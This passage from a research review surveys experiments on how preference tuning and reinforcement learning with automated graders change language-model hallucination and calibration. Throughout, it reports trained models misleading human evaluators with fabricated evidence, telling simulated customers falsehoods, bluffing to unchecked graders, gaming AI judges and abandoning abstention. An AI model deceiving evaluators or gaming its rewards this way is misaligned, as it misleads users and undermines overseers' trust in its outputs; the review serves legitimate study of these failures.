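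A response can have any of the five traits without being false, and not all of them make falsehood more likely. Jargon can make an invented claim sound expert. Vagueness may lower a measured hallucination rate, because a model that makes only broad claims gives a fact-checker little to mark wrong.

Stated confidence is more directly related to hallucination. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model on openings such as "I think it's" in replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula that links scores to choices, a lead of 5.89 points means people should choose the plain version over the hedged one more than 99% of the time. The actual difference in the reward model's training datasets was 9%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the openings contained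 no answer and the reward model had probably seen few texts like them. However, reinforcement learning also produces texts unlike those the raters saw.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added random confidence scores to existing answers, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high, and compared how reward models rated the same answer with a low and a high score. The models consistently favoured the high score, whether annotators had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so raters had probably never rewarded them directly. The reward models must have generalized from something else, perhaps the raters' dislike of hedging.

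Language models trained on preferences were also biased towards high confidence. On a set of common-sense questions, two models from before preference tuning stated a range of confidence levels, while their preference-tuned successors stated high confidence on almost every question. Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Language models trained with this reward model were better calibrated than those trained with the original, and about as accurate. The prompts and the raters' labels were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the reward model.

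The same experiments contain some evidence against a general decline in factual accuracy. Standard preference tuning generally raised accuracy on the six test sets, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But it also made calibration worse, so the models made their remaining errors more confidently, which harms users.

### How a slight bias grows

Even a reward model that copied its raters perfectly could turn a small bias into a large one. If developers measure distance from the SFT model in the usual way (as KL divergence), the best possible solution to the training objective given earlier, where β weights that distance, has a simple form:

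probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(r/β)

Suppose the SFT model answers a question truthfully half the time and gives a polished false answer the other half. If raters choose the false answer 55% of the time, a perfect reward model scores the false answer 0.2 points higher than the true one. With β = 0.1, the false answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the true one, so the trained model gives it 88% of the time. At β = 0.05, this rises to 98%. Real training usually stops short of the optimal solution, but it still shifts the model toward the false answer.

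*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this process for flattery. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether agreement with the user rises or falls depends on its covariance with the learned reward, measured on the starting model's answers. To a first approximation, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than the others. By the same reasoning, training should raise hallucination at first if the starting model's false answers score higher on average than its true answers and abstentions. A reward model can miss many errors without meeting this condition, as long as it still scores truth a little higher overall.

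A regression after preference tuning can therefore come from the raters, from the reward model's imperfect copy of their preferences, or from an optimizer that amplifies a bias too small to cause concern. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that the evidence on flattery is mostly observational and often not enough to identify the cause. If the optimizer is responsible, a larger β or less training should help.

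Researchers can test whether a model has learned to exploit human raters or just the reward model by showing its answers to people. If the model exploits only a quirk in the reward model, people should not be fooled, and a developer who reads some samples has a good chance of noticing the problem. If people approve of more false answers than they did before training, reading samples may not be enough to catch it.

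### A training experiment with human evaluators

In the experiment most often cited for rater exploitation, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and paid people to judge the results. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program for a competition-style problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether people's judgments were right.

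They used three training rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for the reading questions, which learned from people's judgments of earlier arguments about such questions.
- A general reward model, also for the reading questions, which learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- An automated test for the programs, which gave 1 point if the program passed the two simplest unit tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

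The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and a correct judgment on a reading question earned twice as much as a wrong one. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task.

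| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest unit tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that wrong answers became more convincing. In the terms used earlier, d fell from about 0.59 to 0.35 with the task-specific reward model, a drop that rater exploitation predicts but simple guessing does not.

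Wen and colleagues found that neither a few gullible evaluators nor reduced effort explained the result. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three cases. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones (558 seconds against 540).

The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. On reading questions, the models fabricated evidence even before reinforcement learning, but some of it was nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After reinforcement learning, the fabrications were more plausible and the arguments consistent. One model convinced an evaluator of a wrong answer with invented statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. In one example, a wrong program passed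 all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

This is strong evidence that training can make errors harder to find, but weaker evidence about hallucination rates. The model had to choose one of two options, so it couldn't abstain. The researchers counted wrong choices rather than fabricated claims, and wrong choices did not become much more common, so a user would get about as many wrong answers as before but believe more of them. The fabrications were also mostly about a supplied passage, which makes them faithfulness errors.

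The evaluators were also poor judges to begin with, as their error rate of 41–43% on two-option questions was only a little better than chance. They had three minutes, while most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. Raters with more time might have been misled less often by the trained model, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' ability.

In the programming case, no human judgment entered the reward. Wen and colleagues chose the two-test reward to imitate people, after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments. This automated grader produced the largest gain in approval of the three cases. Evidently, an incomplete test suite can also teach a model to fool people. This supports the view that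 weak checking is the problem, whether people or programs do it, but provides little evidence about human raters in particular.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding the right option or a program that passed all the official tests. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On reading questions, the explanations became less convincing because the training did not reward them. This comparison changes only the reward, so it is the best evidence in the paper that the flaws in the reward caused the effect, though it used a smaller sample of 160 questions.

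### The missing stories

The paper described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and much of its importance depends on that description being accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the pipeline was far from standard. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original. But each trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The published checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already answered B 88.5% of the time.

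Chandna and colleagues found two faults that could explain this. First, the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, so the model being trained received only the beginning. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not contain enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for this check, since it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full text.

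Second, neither reward model received any of the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could not check quotations or claims about the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the passage. The language model could therefore reliably raise its reward only by making its arguments sound right.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentioned these choices. That is slightly too harsh, because an appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. But the appendix also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, although the model received part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what happened.

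They then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. To fit it in, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble one from earlier research on debate, in which a checker marks whether each quotation appears in the passage. After these changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

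To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the two faults, missing and shortened passages, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, which contradicts their claim elsewhere in the post that the two faults were entirely responsible for it. Something about Llama 2 or the old prompts must also have contributed, but they did not test these separately. They argue, reasonably, that either cause would make the original result look fragile.

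The ablation also can't rule out that the model became more misleading. When accuracy starts near 50% and the model can't see the evidence, there is little accuracy to lose. Its arguments could still become more persuasive while accuracy stays flat. Only human evaluators could detect that, and Chandna and colleagues ran no new human study. They retrained models in only one of the three settings, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not test whether fixing this changes the result.

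Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the re-examination. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the experiment was a "model organism", a system that researchers build to study a fault. They never prompted the model to deceive, gave it deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such. In their view, human evaluators differ enough from the flawed reward models that deceiving people was still unintended. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that real raters with limited time can't check long articles either.

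The last point has some force, but Chandna and colleagues answer it well. In the earlier debate research that the reward model imitated, judges who could not read the whole story had help, such as an opposing debater or verified quotations, while Wen and colleagues' reward models had neither. A model organism is also different from the standard, innocuous pipeline that the paper claimed to study, so accepting the reply means dropping part of the original claim.

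The human measurements still hold, but the explanation for them has changed. People who had the full passage but little time to read it accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment shows what happens when the reward can't detect errors and the model can't find the right answer. Under those conditions, the arithmetic of guessing predicts that persuasion will be rewarded.

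Those conditions can also arise in ordinary use. When a user asks about an obscure scientist and the model has no search tool, the model may lack the answer, the rater may not look it up, and the reward model has no source to check. The reading experiment probably represents such questions fairly well, except that a real model could say "I don't know". It does not represent tasks where the model, the rater and the reward model all have the relevant document well. For those tasks, the corrected run suggests that a preference-based reward can make a model considerably more accurate.

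Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production, but through user feedback (GPT-4o is the best-known case), and they doubt that we can learn much about paid annotators from the experiment. The same distinction applies to the experiment's own rewards, since Chatbot Arena votes come from users judging answers to their own prompts. Only the task-specific reward model learned from judgments people made as assigned work.

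### Training on simulated customers

Two related papers report much larger effects on truthfulness, but an AI judge provided the preferences. *RLHS* describes experiments that train a chatbot to advise a customer who wants a product with a particular feature. Only the chatbot can see the product details. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, providing 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice. In the main shopping experiment, the customer's satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so the customer would have done better to buy nothing.

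*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what the resulting models said about the feature the customer wanted. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| What the chatbot's information said | What the chatbot told the customer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Nothing about the feature | Unknown | 62.3% | 9.7% |
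| The product lacks it | The product has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| The product lacks it | The product lacks it | 61.9% | 25.8% |

This is a severe factuality regression. "Unknown" answers fell from 62.3% to 9.7%, and the payoff calculation predicts such a drop in abstention when d is close to zero. Missing knowledge can't explain the regression, because the chatbot had the product details in its prompt. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs stayed much closer to the facts than its statements to customers did. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

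*RLHS* also tested the models outside shopping, on TruthfulQA and on HaluEval, a hallucination test. Those trained on immediate satisfaction did worse than the models they started from, even though their training used only shopping conversations. This suggests that rewarding unchecked claims in one domain can damage factual accuracy in others, which is relevant to regressions in commercial models.

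Letting the judge see the outcome before giving its preference largely reversed the effect. Models trained this way told customers when no product met their needs, and both satisfaction and real value rose. In a later study, real people also made better purchases with these models and were more satisfied. This is the result expected from rater exploitation, because the change gave the evaluator better information.

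However, the evaluator in training was a language model playing a customer, and the AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favored flattery much more than people did. Real customers might be more suspicious of a seller's chatbot, or they might be just as easily pleased. The setting also resembles user feedback more than paid rating, since the simulated customer judges advice about its own purchase. A paid rater whose instructions include the product details could easily catch most of these falsehoods by comparing the chatbot's claims with those details.

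## Training experiments with automated graders

In the experiments below, no person scored answers during reinforcement learning. A program compared each answer with a reference, ran some other check on it, or sent it to an AI judge. If models trained this way still become more likely to state falsehoods, factuality can regress without human raters.

Most of these experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question, often eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Standard GRPO gives every part of an answer the same credit, including irrelevant sentences.

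### Maths problems with no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They prompted each model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. But every problem had a reference answer, and a reply earned a point only if it matched that answer, so "I don't know" never earned a point.

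Before and after training, the researchers tested the models on unanswerable questions. Some were word problems with missing information, and others were factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" Refusals fell in all four models on every test set, by more than 80% in the worst cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of one set of faulty word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The training data contained only maths, so the drop on factual questions supports the idea that a habit of always answering can carry over from one domain to another.

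To test the cause, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. Models earned the point on these problems by answering "I don't know". The table shows how often the trained models refused unanswerable questions.

| Model | Word problems: ordinary training | Word problems: with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: ordinary training | Factual questions: with 10% unanswerable |
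|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model refused reliably only when 30% of the problems in the mix were unanswerable. With the 10% mix, accuracy on solvable maths problems usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, though it fell by up to 10 on a set of only 40 problems.

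The algorithm and the starting models were the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that the models stopped refusing because refusals never paid. It is weaker evidence that the repaired models became honest about what they don't know. Suppose a model thinks that a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and that it would solve the problem with probability p if it were answerable. Under the new reward, refusing pays better than answering only when

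q > (1 − q)p

If the model is sure that the problem has an answer, q is zero and guessing still has a higher expected reward than refusing, however small p is. The reward therefore trains a model to spot faulty questions rather than to admit ignorance. The eight test sets also include no answerable factual questions. A model that refused 99% of the unanswerable questions might have refused many answerable ones too.

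The measure is also narrow, because a refusal counted only if the model gave "I don't know" as its final answer in the required format. A model that pointed out the missing number in another way got no credit.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

If training on checked answers makes models guess more, reasoning models should hallucinate more than ordinary ones, since developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared 12 models in six pairs, each with one reasoning model and one ordinary model. They used TruthfulQA, a Chinese counterpart called HaluQA, and a part of HaluEval in which the model must pick the correct one of two answers. The reasoning models did worse across the three tests. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On HaluEval,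 R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%.

Only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were themselves trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were Qwen and Llama models trained by distillation, in which they learned to imitate R1's written reasoning. Some of the steepest declines occurred in these distilled models. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 36.7% to 6.9% on TruthfulQA. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about automated graders than it would be if all six models had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

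Some of the HaluEval scores are also strange. Random guessing would score 50%, but the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 11.6% and its ordinary counterpart scored 38.4%. The false options may have been unusually plausible, or many outputs may have been incomplete or in the wrong format, in which case the scores would partly measure something other than hallucination.

Li and Ng give three theoretical reasons why a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one could increase hallucination.

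- Noisy updates: when right answers are rare, most attempts teach the model nothing and a few cause large changes. If the chance of a right answer is p, the size of the noise relative to the average update is √((1 − p)/p). This equals 1 at p = 50% and about 10 at p = 1%.
- Forced variety: to find rare right answers, the model has to keep trying different ones, and many of these will be false.
- Dead ends: a model that always gives the same wrong answer earns 0 every time, so the training gives it no push to change.

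None of these fully explains a regression. Noise can move a model in any direction, so it does not by itself favour falsehoods. A dead end explains why a false answer survives training, but not why the model gives more false answers after training than before. The argument from forced variety holds only if training keeps answers varied, which experiments can check.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found the opposite in Qwen3-8B. They trained it with GRPO on maths problems and tested it on a 2024 competition, with eight attempts per problem. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They also grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy wherever confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

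Their explanation is that accuracy is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that this is one optimal solution, because a model that divided its probability among several correct responses would score just as well. But the reward does not favour keeping that variety, so it is not surprising that the model lost it.

The model also became more accurate, so these results show only that its confidence became a worse guide to its errors, as happened with preference tuning in the experiments by Leng and colleagues. This damage seems avoidable. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after its reasoning and rewarded the two parts separately. Accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.128, compared with 0.435 in the original model. Earlier methods that combined accuracy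 and calibration in one reward improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

### Falsehoods inside correct answers

A grader that checks only the final answer can also teach a model specific falsehoods. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Mount Everest. While reasoning, the model suggests that Everest is in Arizona, then drops the idea and answers correctly. The response gets full marks, so GRPO makes all of it more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

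To find out whether models learn these sentences, they trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of 3,609 questions. One came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and the other from QuALITY, a collection about stories and articles. For each question, they picked a random response with the correct final answer, and GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement from its reasoning. They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. Their main measure was

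average rate of choosing the falsehood after the update − rate just before it

where the update is the training step that rewarded the response. For comparison, they did the same with falsehoods that the models produced on questions outside the training set.

After the update, the models chose rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often and unrewarded ones 0.17 points more often. The effect appeared in all six models and on both sets of questions, and it persisted after a second pass through the training data. A penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

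Retracting a falsehood did not help either. On TriviaQA, the models learned the statements they had retracted almost as strongly as those they had not, with a difference of at most 0.18 points in any model. This is a problem for reasoning training, which encourages models to try ideas and abandon them. The practice is harmless in algebra, where the model is learning a method, but trivia questions have no method to learn, and the abandoned ideas are falsehoods.

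The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because of how GRPO sets the size of an update. If a share s of the group's answers is correct, standard GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of √((1 − s)/s). The weight is 2.6 when one answer out of eight is correct and 0.58 when six are. Training therefore reinforces a falsehood in a correct answer much more strongly when few of the group's answers are correct.

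Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, so the models had many falsehoods to learn. But they also answered more test questions correctly after training. The multiple-choice test can't show whether the new falsehoods would reach a user because, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge, a model that chooses a falsehood from a list would not necessarily volunteer it.

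The true answer also seems to be missing from the list, because "none of the above" counted as the correct choice when it replaced one of the options. The main result therefore shows that the models came to prefer their own falsehoods to other falsehoods, not to the truth. The result with "none of the above" is more worrying, because the models chose that option 7.23 points less often after the rewarded update, while falsehoods from outside the training set showed no consistent trend. Choosing "none of the above" is a form of abstention, though recognizing that three options are wrong is different from saying "I don't know" to an open question.

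A second test partly answers the objection about free text. Given only the original question, the models assigned a much higher probability to the rewarded falsehoods after the update, with no comparable rise for unrewarded falsehoods. But the unrewarded falsehoods came from questions that the models never trained on, so the two groups differ in more than the reward. Falsehoods from failed answers to the same training questions would make a closer comparison.

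Li and Ng had already proposed a remedy for this kind of problem, in which another model compares each sentence of the reasoning with a supplied source, such as a Wikipedia passage. A sentence scores 1 if the source supports it, −1 if the source contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average of these scores to the score for the final answer. Training then makes a contradicted sentence less likely even in a correct response, and a supported sentence more likely even in a failed one.

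The researchers trained three models on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. It also did better on HaluEval than the same model trained with ordinary GRPO on the same data. The two versions gave responses of about the same length, so length can't explain the difference. This result supports the idea that unchecked reasoning does harm, but it does not show that ordinary GRPO made the model worse than it was before training.

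### Changing what the grader pays for

If the payoffs cause hallucination, changing only the payoffs should reduce it. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *FaithRL*, where they trained two models on questions that require combining facts from several supplied documents. Some questions lacked a necessary document. The correct response to those was "I don't know", which earned the same reward as any other correct answer.

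The table gives averages over three test sets. "Correct" includes refusals of unanswerable questions, and "hallucinated" means any wrong answer that isn't a refusal. The remaining responses, not shown, are needless refusals.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: hallucinated | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
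| Ordinary GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| Li and Ng's method | 73.0% | 11.8% | 66.0% | 18.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Ordinary GRPO reduced hallucination in both models, so reinforcement learning with an automated grader doesn't always increase hallucination. The hallucinations measured were faithfulness errors, because the model was given the documents, so the result may not hold for facts it has to recall from training.

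Whether Qwen2.5-7B improved also depends on the denominator. Hallucinations fell from 16.2% to 14.4% of all questions, but rose from about 50% to 84% of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, because needless refusals fell from 16.0% to 2.8%. Refusing earned no reward when the documents contained the answer, so the model learned to refuse less often in those cases.

Gui and colleagues then changed the payoffs. A correct response earns y points, a hallucination costs x points and a needless refusal earns 0, where x is the starting model's rate of correct answers and y its hallucination rate. On a question that has an answer, a guess therefore pays on average only when the model's chance of being right exceeds

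x/(x + y)

With the starting rates for Qwen2.5-7B in the table, this is about 81%. The new payoffs alone cut the model's hallucination rate from 14.4% under ordinary GRPO to 8.8%, but also lowered its rate of correct answers by 3 points. Adding a check on each step of the reasoning cut the hallucination rate to 7.3% and recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Most of the reduction in hallucinations thus came from the payoffs, as expected from the guessing threshold.

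In a test by Gui and colleagues, Li and Ng's method reduced Llama's hallucinations but left Qwen with more than it had before training. Gui and colleagues argue that checking whether each sentence is true does not ensure that it is relevant, so a model can earn points for true statements that do not lead to the answer. The result calls for some caution because they were testing a rival to their own method, but it suggests that a factuality reward can itself be exploited.

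### Claims that the grader can't check

Automated graders can usually check some claims more easily than others. A test can prove that a program is wrong by finding an input on which it fails, but passing the test doesn't prove that the program is right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what a model learns if it is rewarded for both verdicts despite this difference.

In their code experiment, a model reads a short Python function. It can answer "correct", which earns b points without any check, or it can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which earns r points if the input works. Suppose that the function has a bug and that the model's attempts to expose it succeed with probability p. The false verdict earns b every time, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. GRPO rewards whichever does better within the group, so honesty should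 survive only if

pr/b > 1

The 3-billion-parameter coding model had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If "correct" earns 1 point, a working input must therefore earn more than about 1.36 points, or the model will learn to bluff.

They tested this rule in seven conditions. Four used Datalog, a simple logic language in which the model had to say whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The reward was b for saying that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof, and r for a verified demonstration that it doesn't. No run above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse, which they define as an honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. On the main Datalog task, the runs at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed. At 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four runs but recovered to 68–85%.

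The runs at 0.95 survived because p is not fixed. A model rewarded only for valid demonstrations gets better at producing them, and if p rises fast enough, honesty becomes the better-rewarded choice before the model has abandoned it. To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control in which honest attempts received r at random, at the starting model's success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving did not increase it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a real check survived, and all nine controls collapsed.

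The code results follow the rule more loosely. Honesty collapsed in both code models at a ratio of 0.95 but not at 2. At 1.25, it first fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended. This happened because half of the training functions had no bugs, and learning to call those correct made the models call buggy functions correct too. Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the reverse problem. At a ratio of 3, the two models recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

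The models that bluffed still held information about whether a conclusion followed but no longer reported it, so missing knowledge does not explain the bluffing. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the main Datalog model's internal activity to tell whether a conclusion followed. The same classifier still distinguished problems where it followed from those where it didn't in all ten models that started from the main model and collapsed during training, and it did so well.

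The same rule can also produce too much abstention. In another of the seven conditions, a small model answered school maths problems and earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. Here the grader rewards "I don't know" without checking, since it always scores λ points more than a wrong answer. The rule then reduces to the guessing threshold, and because the model was right 70.1% of the time, penalties above about 2.3 points should make it abstain on everything. In the experiments, it kept answering at penalties slightly above that point but switched to abstaining at a higher one. An automated grader can therefore lead a model to make false claims or to abstain too much, depending on which response it rewards without checking.

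Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately built the flaw into the code reward. They had a set of hidden tests that would have exposed every false "correct", but did not run them because they wanted to imitate bugs that real tests miss. Each code result also comes from a single run. It is unknown how often commercial rewards contain the same flaw, but coding agents' reports of finding no problems are an obvious place to look for it.

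### Errors that people miss

If models learn to exploit human raters, the errors left after training should be harder for people to find. Wen and colleagues observed this when they trained on flawed rewards. However, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with accurate automated graders may have the same effect, which would make it a less useful sign that human raters are the cause.

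Researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train a model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images, rewarding it for correct answers. They then had the trained and untrained models describe a set of images and collected 100 errors from each model's descriptions. Ten participants judged whether sentences from the descriptions matched the images, without knowing which model had written each sentence. The participants caught 70% of the untrained model's errors and 60% of the trained model's.

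The reward did not depend on whether an error would fool anyone, but the errors still became harder to spot, most likely because training removed the easy ones first. An earlier group of volunteers had shown which false claims in the training and test questions were easy to detect. The trained model's error rate on questions about obvious falsehoods fell by 58%, from 46.6% to 19.4%. On questions about hard-to-detect ones, such as whether a boat is made of wood, it fell by 36%, from 67.3% to 43.2%. Subtle errors therefore became less common but made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

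A rise in the share of errors that people miss is therefore not enough to implicate human raters. The total number of errors they miss is more informative. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, that total rose because wrong answers became more convincing without becoming rarer. Here it is less clear whether the total rose. The model's overall error rate on the researchers' questions fell from 39% to 23%, which would outweigh the lower detection rate, so people would miss fewer errors in total. In a separate test of image descriptions, the hallucination rate barely moved (29.6% to 28.8%), and in that case people would miss more errors than before.

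Pang and colleagues also tried a reward that penalized an error more heavily if the volunteers had done badly on the question. People caught 77.2% of the resulting model's errors, and the model was slightly more accurate overall than the one trained on accuracy alone. A developer can make errors easier to find without giving up accuracy, at least on this task. The human study covered only one model, and with 100 errors per version, a difference of 10 points could partly be chance.

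### When the grader is an AI judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers had the reference answers but used them only for measurement.

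The reward kept rising during training, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. The judge's verdicts also agreed less and less with the reference answers. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and this happened faster with an even weaker judge. When the same starting model was trained on the same problems using the reference answers instead, accuracy reached about 77%, so the quality of the grading explains the difference.

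They then had the model also play a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge voted. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level for much longer, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the critic kept the detection rate d from falling. This matters in practice because a developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and persuaded the judge almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

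This is the pattern that rater exploitation predicts, but the experiment used no human raters. It measured wrong solutions to maths problems rather than invented facts, but a judge without access to sources would probably find invented facts at least as hard to detect.

### From small models to frontier models

Apart from the Gemini experiment, the researchers trained models with 1 to about 30 billion parameters. The runs were also short. Bottman and Oblomkov trained for 30 to 200 steps, and Atmakuru and Goyal mostly went through their questions once. Commercial developers train much larger models on a wider mixture of tasks, and it is hard to say whether the effects would be larger or smaller under those conditions.

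More capable models know more facts and may be better at recognizing their own mistakes, so they should produce fewer falsehoods that a grader could reward. The only direct evidence here on model size is inconclusive. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had a weaker tendency to learn rewarded falsehoods than the 4-billion-parameter model on the story questions (4.44 points against 5.85), but a slightly stronger tendency on general knowledge (3.77 against 3.19).

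None of these controlled experiments trains a model only on maths and code and then counts its wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, which is the test people most want to see. Shi and colleagues come closest, but their factual questions have no answers, such as where all the aliens live. A model that stops refusing to answer those might still decline to guess a stranger's birthday. These experiments haven't shown that the two habits weaken together, though it would be natural to expect it.

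Frontier developers may also have already changed their rewards so that models have less reason to guess. Giving credit for "I don't know" on a tenth of the problems is easy, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's high abstention rate shows that a commercial reasoning model can decline to answer. Outsiders who don't know how a developer rewards abstention can't conclude that RLVR raised hallucination just because the developer used it.

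Most of these experiments study one kind of training in isolation. Open models with a published RLVR stage, such as Tülu 3, let researchers look for the same effects in a complete training pipeline.

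## Open models tested after each training stage

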